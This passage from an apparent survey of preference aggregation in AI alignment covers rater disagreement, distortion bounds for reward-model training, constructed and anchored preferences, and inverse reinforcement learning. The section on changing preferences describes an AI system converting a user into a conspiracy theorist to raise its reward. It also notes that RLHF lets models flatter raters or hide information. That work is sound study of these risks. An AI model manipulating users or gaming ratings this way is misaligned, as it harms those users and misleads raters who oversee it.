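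The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle such comparisons. Harsanyi thought people could make them by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. Rough comparisons are often enough. B has the higher average value as long as the 40%'s preference is more than 1.5 times as strong as the 60%'s, so a developer doesn't need to know whether the ratio is 5 or 20. If a developer refuses to compare people, the training procedure still gives their preferences some set of weights.

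### How much people disagree

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants rated replies from up to four models to their opening message. Among a representative sample of Americans, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when it appeared with three random others, compared with 25% if all the models had been equally popular.

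They also simulated a small group choosing one model for everyone. Groups of 10 tended to make worse choices for the population than groups of 100, and all-male groups tended to choose worse models for everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population was slightly better than with a representative group of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

These figures reflect more than differences in values. Participants chose their own topics, so some models may have done well because of the questions they received. Many conversations were about controversial subjects because the researchers asked for them, and the sample was mostly Western and English-speaking.

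Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies, which were the same for everyone who saw that prompt. The researchers had selected most of the replies to reflect different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people towards each end. The English replies of 21 language models clustered at the secular, individualist end, in a range that covered only 41% of participants' scores.

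Part of this spread is probably chance. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts tested the two main value dimensions, so even somebody who picked replies at random would often end up some way from the middle.

Ordinary training data may understate disagreement because the answers people compare are so alike. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply expressing traditional values. When they asked the model for four replies representing diverse values, 60% did. Raters who never see a traditional reply cannot show that they would prefer one. The researchers used this method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can measure disagreement on each one.

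To measure how much people differ, researchers also need repeated judgements from the same person, because people often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use their memory of a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply only 68.0% of the time. If each person had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, they would repeat their own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two people with identical tastes would agree equally often. The 63% to 77% agreement that Casper and colleagues cited is therefore compatible with raters who hardly differ. Ten people are too few to fix the rate at which people repeat their choices precisely, and it would be higher for pairs with an obvious winner.

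### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility a training method can lose when people differ. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best possible policy and that of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best policy would give people twice as much utility on average. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the user's own utilities but the same reliability, β, for everyone.

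If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

even with unlimited users. Standard reward-model training has a higher worst case, which is at most the square of this number when the language model is free to move as far as it likes from its starting point.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
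|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss arises because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. At β = 5, a difference of 0.01 in utility raises the chance of choosing the better answer by about 1.25 percentage points. A difference of 1 raises it by only 49 points, though a proportional increase would be 125 points. Strong preferences therefore count for up to 2.53 times less per unit of utility than weak ones, which is the guarantee in the table.

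Suppose, with β = 5, that 20% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost exactly cancel out, so every answer wins about half of its comparisons. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't reveal which one is special. If there are many answers, any method will nearly always choose one of the others, even though the special answer is worth 2.5 times as much on average.

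Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point, and this can make the loss much larger. Suppose that 3% of users value answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0, while the other 97% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Nearly all the training comparisons involve c. With β = 5, b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores b above a. If the original model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps it that way, training pushes the model towards b, which is worth 0.03 on average, instead of a, which is worth 0.19. Gölz and colleagues proved that such losses can grow exponentially with β. Their proof requires comparisons that include answers the model rarely writes, and they leave open whether standard training does as badly without this mismatch.

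They also proved that a method called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it doesn't use a reward model. For the Condorcet cycle of letters, it would send each letter a third of the time. Nash learning can still do worse than standard training in some cases. With the answers A, B and C and people who always choose their favourite, Nash learning picks A, because a majority prefers it to each of the others, while standard training picks B, which is worth more on average.

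All these results depend on comparing utilities between people. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β and the same utility range from 0 to 1, so they assume that equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences.

### One policy for different kinds of user

A system with no information about its users has to treat them all alike, and even a system with that information may need a common policy on matters such as safety. Shirali and colleagues studied what such a policy should optimize when users belong to several types, each with its own reward function. They proved that, under mild conditions, the only well-defined objective is a weighted sum of the types' rewards, with the plain average as the natural choice.

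A type's choices reveal only the differences between its own scores. Suppose one type scores A at 2 and B at 0, while another scores A at 0 and B at 1. A developer who ranks answers by their lowest score finds a tie at 0. Adding 3 to both of the second type's scores changes none of its choices, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 0 for B. Adding 3 to the first type's scores instead puts B ahead, 1 to 0. The average favours A by 0.5 in every case. Like Gölz and colleagues, Shirali and colleagues assume that rewards relate to choices in the same way for everyone, which makes the units of the scores comparable across types.

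They then proved that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. To see how much this might matter with real opinions, they estimated each political group's reward for every possible answer to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer came up in simulated comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. The results show that real disagreement can make the ranking depend on how often each answer is compared. They don't show how often chatbot training goes wrong, because the questions asked people about themselves, such as whether they would consider buying an electric car.

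If developers know which pairs of judgements came from the same person, they can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct for it. If one rater of each type judges every pair of options, they can learn the average reward gap exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose three types have reward gaps of 2, −1 and 0.5 in favour of B over A. Each type's odds of choosing B are the exponential of its gap. The product of these odds is exp(2 − 1 + 0.5), so the raters are about 4.5 times as likely to agree on B as to agree on A. Developers can therefore work out the sum of the gaps from the unanimous judgements, and divide it by three to get the average.

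This method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly from such data and reliably finds the best policy must also discard those pairs. They tested the method on chatbot replies with three simulated types, which preferred long, short and medium-length replies. Its reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooled training. Pooled training did fairly well here, so the benefit may be small when preferences differ along one simple dimension.

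Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider systems that know which groups a user belongs to. Their method learns a policy that uses this information and gives every group the best possible guarantee at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees was worth on average 1.08 times what the new method provided, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 times for serving the coffees at random. Most of the improvement over Nash learning therefore came from avoiding the harm that population-wide training did to some groups. The test also relies on ratings being comparable between people.

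A system does not have to maximise an average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three other aims: covering the range of views people hold, following a particular perspective on request, and giving each answer as often as people in some population would. They warn that matching a whole population can hide large errors about the groups within it. Suppose two equal-sized groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

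## Preferences that people do not know or have not yet formed

Any method for combining people's preferences needs each person to have preferences in the first place. People often answer questions about what they want without really knowing, and this can happen in three ways:

- **They have a settled preference but cannot report it.** A rater may pick the shorter of two replies nearly every time and sincerely believe that length makes no difference.
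- **Their values imply a preference that they have never worked out.** Someone who cares about privacy may never have considered whether a chatbot should remember their medical questions, but would reach the same answer whenever they thought it through.
- **They have no preference until someone asks.** A shopper may have no idea whether a bottle of wine is worth $12 or $25 to them, and settle on a figure because of something in the question. Psychologists call this a constructed preference.

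Asking the same question again on another day, in different words, can help show whether a person has a preference. The rater who likes short replies would keep choosing them, and only their explanation for the choice would be wrong. But unstable answers do not prove that a person had no preference. The person who cares about privacy might answer carelessly at first and change their mind after reflection, and someone forced to choose between options they cannot rank may never settle on an answer.

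A better test is to push people at random towards different answers, then let them think, practise or learn more. If their values already implied an answer, they should reach it regardless of the initial push, but if their first answer created the preference, they should stay close to it.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between paired bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

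Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. They prefer the safe bet to the long shot, are indifferent between the long shot and $7, prefer $7 to $4, and are indifferent between $4 and the safe bet. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

The researchers ran three experiments. The last two columns show how often the prices contradicted the choice, first when people had chosen the safe bet and then when they had chosen the long shot:

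| People | Price | Payoffs | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | To sell | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | To buy | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | To sell | Real | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness cannot easily explain why one kind of reversal was so much more common than the other. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference does not explain the reversals well either, because students felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about their other choices.

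Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot above the safe bet, but this had almost no effect on their choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

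The economists David Grether and Charles Plott described their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They changed the method in several ways to try to eliminate preference reversal, but Collins and James (2015) report that it persisted through every change. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Recent preregistered experiments have reproduced the effect at about the usual rates, so it is one of the more dependable findings in this field.

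It is less clear what the reversals show about preferences. People might have settled preferences that their choices reveal, but be bad at setting prices. Reversals were less common with buying prices, which fits this view because students asked far too much when selling long shots. But the prices could equally be right and the choices mistaken. If people focus on losses when choosing and on prizes when pricing, the reversals alone cannot show which response, if either, reflects what they wanted beforehand.

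### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness*, a 2003 study by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, comes closer to testing whether people can be pushed in different directions. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students could end up buying a product at these prices.

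The digits have nothing to do with the keyboard's value, but students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for it, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they agree to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, they must value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Their later answers fit together, but they all depend on an arbitrary first one. Someone could therefore pass a consistency test with dozens of decisions even if they didn't have those preferences before the test.

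Comparing products instead of pricing them solves only part of the problem. A number that raises all of a student's prices does not affect the choice between the keyboard and the trackball, but it does affect the choice between the keyboard and $30, because the student has to decide how much money a keyboard is worth. Raters who weigh honesty against kindness also have to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and something in the instructions or the first example could determine their answer.

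Evidence on whether these results replicate is mixed. The research blog Data Colada examined a replication of another of the study's experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms. The blog also found that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the original results because they were so strong. Collins describes a less successful attempt in *Replicating anchoring effects*. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects for common market goods. Arbitrary numbers probably influence the prices people name, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

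### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He accepted that people's first answers are often impulsive and inconsistent, but argued that they have stable preferences, which they discover through practice, feedback and real incentives. If he is right, most of these experiments ended too early to reveal participants' stable preferences.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from markets. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals. They still found reversals in the first round of an auction, but Collins and James credit Cox and Grether with making reversals less frequent. In auctions of this kind, reversals also tend to shrink in dollar terms between the opening and closing prices.

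However, people may change their bids in an auction without learning anything about what they want. Someone who asks $7 for a long-shot bet and sees others sell it for $4 may copy the market price. To rule this out, researchers need to check whether people who start from different numbers end up with the same valuation.

Ariely and colleagues tested how people price listening to a noise, which has no market. They played 132 people a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths, and heard the tone whenever a randomly drawn payment was higher than their price. Everyone knew what the tone was like and saw the same range of possible payments. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted 59.6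 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those first asked about 10 cents. The researchers report that experience did not reduce the difference, which counts against the idea that people were discovering a value they already had.

Nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice, and Plott's hypothesis may well be true of things people buy every week. It is less reassuring about people who rate AI outputs, because a rater typically judges each pair of replies once, gets no feedback, and never finds out whether the chosen reply helped anyone. Even if raters have underlying preferences, their work gives them little chance to discover them.

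### Mistakes about one's own choices and feelings

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). This is called choice blindness. Later studies found it for moral attitudes too, although people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

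Wu ran a similar experiment on AI outputs. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the rejected answer for "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

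The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for Wu's conclusion that annotators' preferences are unstable. Participants made their choices before the replies were swapped, and ordinary annotation involves no swap, so the recorded choices could still be accurate. Some participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and others may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Some of their explanations fitted the reply they had originally chosen. The results are better evidence that developers should not trust raters' explanations of their choices.

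There is stronger evidence that a false report can change a preference. Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices. Wu also cites evidence that secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. These people seem to have inferred what they wanted from what they thought they had chosen.

People also make mistakes about how they will feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. For example, young academics expected being denied tenure to make them unhappier than it made those who had been denied it. In 2012, critics argued that much of the gap between predicted and reported feelings arose because people were asked to predict how they would feel about an event but were later asked how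 they felt in general. Wilson and Gilbert defended the finding.

If this is right, someone may firmly prefer a job that they would turn down if they could foresee how it would feel. This person wanted to be happy before anyone asked about the job, but wrongly predicted that the job would make them happy. Better information would help them, but it would not reveal a preference that someone has not yet formed.

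### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two public datasets. PRISM is Kirk and colleagues' collection of chatbot ratings, and PluriHarms contains people's scores of how harmful prompts are, on a similar scale from 0 to 100. When the same person had scored two very similar items, the researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as a contradiction.

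| Dataset | Similar pairs | Contradictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

The median rater in PRISM contradicted themselves on 56.4% of their pairs. This is much higher than the overall rate, so relatively consistent raters must have supplied most of the pairs. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates contradiction, because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

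To understand these contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt differently. One person had scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 57% of the cases reflected no real preference and 32% a constructed one. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the sample does not show how often people contradict themselves on identical replies.

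The classification is also partly circular. The researchers put a case in the "no real preference" group when its content gave people no plausible basis for having one, so all the greetings could be expected to end up there. Participants in PRISM also scored several replies together, so the same greeting might deserve a higher score next to three bad replies than next to three good ones.

Random answers do limited harm to a reward model. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference between two replies and pick at random, while the rest pick A three times out of four. A still wins 65% of the comparisons, though the score gap shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.6. Wu found that randomly reversing 10% of the labels in a large dataset lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

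Labeling errors do more harm when they fall mostly on close decisions. Reversing the 30% of labels for which the reward model gave the two replies the closest scores removed nearly all of what it had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest score differences did much less damage. But this test exaggerates the problem because it reverses every label in the group, and raters with no preference would pick the "wrong" reply only about half the time.

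Answers that depend on wording or layout are a bigger problem. If everybody responds to the same irrelevant feature, collecting more data will not remove its influence, and the reward model will learn to score that feature. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, so selecting for consistency may favour people who rate almost everything as harmful.

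Consistency checks can also miss differences in how raters understand a criterion. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet each rater's answers can be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others, changing the order of the replies, and interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

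### When an AI system changes what people want

Preferences can also change after people form them, and AI systems may cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who wants to be healthier. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and later preferences.

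The problem is harder when the assistant can influence which version of Alice it will have to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues analyse this by extending the usual reinforcement learning model so that a person can have a different reward function in each state of mind. The system can then change both the world and the reward function used to evaluate its actions.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob does not currently want to become one, so showing him the first theory scores −100. Once he believes the theories, he wants to see more, and each one scores 100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove more generally that, in simple cases with one irreversible change, a system that plans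 far enough ahead will bring about the change if the person would be more satisfied on average afterward.

Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him, but it can go wrong in other cases. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing them, even if he later began to doubt them. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

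Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those the person had at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
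| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves the way they change unaffected | Often allows the AI to do nothing |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to decide which set is correct |
| All those the person could come to have, if every one rates the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows the AI to do nothing |

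They argue that current methods already imply answers to this question, although nobody chose those answers deliberately. Recommender systems that maximise clicks serve the preferences people have at each moment. Standard RLHF is closer to serving the preferences people end up with, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

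No formula can choose among the eight answers, because the numbers can be the same for good influence and bad. Suppose the system introduced Bob to opera instead of conspiracy theories, and he disliked it at first but later loved it. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy-theory case, yet many people would be glad of the change.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should therefore try to govern it. They cite an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They criticise the last answer in the table because inaction always passes its test, so a system might rarely act. They propose letting a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits. For example, the system should not increase conflict between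 the person's short-term wants and long-term values.

Another of their limits requires that people, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, endorse what happened to them. Alone, this would allow Bob's conversion, since Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad he learned "the truth". Kanwal and Tran therefore also want protections against manipulation and false beliefs, but they only sketch how to build such a system and do not test it. Requiring Bob's approval both before and after the change would prevent the conversion, but it would also stop a teacher from getting a reluctant child to enjoy reading.

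## What behaviour reveals about a person's utility function

An AI system can't observe a person's preferences directly, so it has to infer them from what the person does. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

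Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It suits tasks that people can do but can't easily describe as a reward, such as scrambling an egg. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

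Economists independently developed a very similar method, partly to predict how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past data hardly show what Danes would do if the tax were lower. By estimating what Danes want from a car, economists could predict that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax would make most people better off and cut emissions.

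Both methods follow the same steps:

1. Record the situations people faced and what they chose.
2. Assume a rule that connects what people want with what they choose.
3. Find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable under that rule.

The usual rule extends the Bradley-Terry model to long-term consequences. Under this rule, people usually pick the option that leads to more total reward, but less reliably when the totals are close.

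### Two rewards for one bus ride

Suppose Nora can take bus 5 to the beach or bus 7 to a museum, and she always takes bus 5. She may prefer the beach, or she may just like the bus. These two reward functions fit her choices equally well:

| | Nora likes the beach | Nora likes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Riding bus 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Riding bus 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Day at the beach | 3 | 0 |
| Day at the museum | 1 | 0 |

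Under both, bus 5 leads to a total of 3 and bus 7 to a total of 1. We can turn one into the other by giving each place a number, h, and changing the reward for every step:

new reward = old reward + h(next place) − h(current place)

Here h is 3 for the beach, 1 for the museum, and 0 at the start and end of the day. Riding bus 5 gains 3 points because it leads to the beach, and the day at the beach then loses them. As Rawat and Rust explain, changes of this kind never affect which behaviour is best in the original setting, whatever the values of h. (If later rewards count for less, h for the next place has to shrink by the same factor.)

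The two functions predict different choices if the buses swap routes. If Nora likes the beach, she will switch to bus 7, and if she likes bus 5, she will stay on it. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine the reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. But the proof assumes we already know how the person's choices depend on the reward.

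### When the person might be making mistakes

If Nora still takes bus 5 after the swap, she might like the bus, but she might also love the beach and board bus 5 out of habit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that no amount of observation can rule out explanations like this.

They describe a person as a planner combined with a reward function. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including habits, biases and errors. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then:

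π = p(R)

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply produce the behaviour π whatever the reward function is. Nora's bus rides are therefore compatible with her loving the beach, hating it or not caring about it. Three explanations fit any behaviour at all:

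| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 point for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 point for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else |
| Acts the same way whatever the rewards are | Nothing, since every action earns 0 |

Swapping the buses can't separate these explanations, because each of them correctly predicts everything Nora would do after the swap too.

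This matters to an assistant that is meant to help Nora, because it should take her to the beach under some explanations and keep her away from it under others. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or imitate her. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

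### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the person's behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
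2. Each explanation in the table is just a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for doing this". All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes little more than two minus signs. The intended explanation is therefore about as simple as one in which the person wants the exact opposite.
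4. The intended explanation is probably longer than those in the table, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

Suppose it takes a million bits to describe Nora's behaviour, and each explanation in the table takes another 100 bits. If describing her biases takes another 10,000 bits, the intended explanation gets almost no probability, because the standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit.

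The fourth step is a conjecture that Mindermann and Armstrong support with examples. For instance, an account of someone's biases would have to explain why an arbitrary number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

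Reward models have the same ambiguity. In the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability parameter, β, raters choose A over B 75% of the time if β is 1 and A scores 1.1 more than B, or if β is −1 and A scores 1.1 less. Developers reasonably assume that β is positive, meaning that raters tend to pick what they prefer, but the comparisons cannot confirm this.

### What the theorem assumes

The observer in the theorem knows what the person would do in every situation but nothing about how the person thinks, so observing more behaviour cannot help, though information about the person's mind might. The theorem also allows every possible planner, including one that always picks the worst option.

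The result about simplicity also depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the intended explanation is a single symbol. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously do better. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the problem remains if a program's running time counts as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each explanation in the table has a trivially simple part. Requiring both parts to be equally complex would exclude these three explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one that treats Nora as a perfect planner on weekdays and as indifferent at weekends.

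People nevertheless constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. Any reply to the theorem has to include such assumptions.

### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought

According to the theory of resource rationality, many apparent mistakes are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. Someone who buys the first acceptable kettle may miss a slightly better one but save an hour of reading reviews. If people generally put as much thought into a decision as it is worth, a learner can ignore most planners, including the perverse ones.

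This theory can also explain the usual choice rule. Rawat and Rust describe a 2015 proof by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay about people who can acquire information at a cost before choosing. If they acquire the best amount of information and have no initial reason to favour either of two options, A and B, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of d/c, where d is how much better A is than B and c measures the cost of information.

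If someone chooses A 75% of the time, d/c is about 1.1, where d is how much the choice matters to the person and c is how hard thinking is for them. But d could be 1.1 with a c of 1, or 11 with a c of 10, so an observer has to assume a value for c to work out d.

Economists often interpret the formula differently. In their models, people always choose what is best for them at that moment, for reasons the observer can't see. The 25% of choices that went to B could therefore be mistakes, attempts to save effort, or good decisions made for private reasons. An assistant should help with the mistakes and leave the good decisions alone, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

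Mindermann and Armstrong object that it would be extremely hard to work out which biases are efficient. A habit may have made sense only in the environment where humans evolved. To treat it as efficient there, the learner has to assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, but the use of contraception shows that the two differ.

Researchers often choose a level of rationality by trial and error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, assumes that people attend to some features of a task more reliably than others. It sets the high and low levels of rationality by testing which values work best with simulated human feedback, so these values do not come from the people whose preferences a robot would learn.

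### Beliefs and shared knowledge

If we don't know what a person believes, even a perfectly rational act can be consistent with opposite preferences. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means the players show their cards and the better hand wins. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

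Knowing Alice's beliefs would settle the question. Knowing what people want can also reveal their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study that assumed professional tennis players want to win and used their serves to infer how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. But in each case the researcher must already know either what people believe or what they want. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which would be wrong for anyone who misjudges an opponent.

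Mindermann and Armstrong suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. If she were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no such labels.

Shared knowledge about people can fill some of these gaps. For example, if someone cares about their health, we can infer that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Language models can learn such assumptions from text in which people explain what they want and regret. This probably helps a great deal in familiar situations. But writing is behaviour too, so the theorem applies to it unless the learner assumes that people usually mean what they write.

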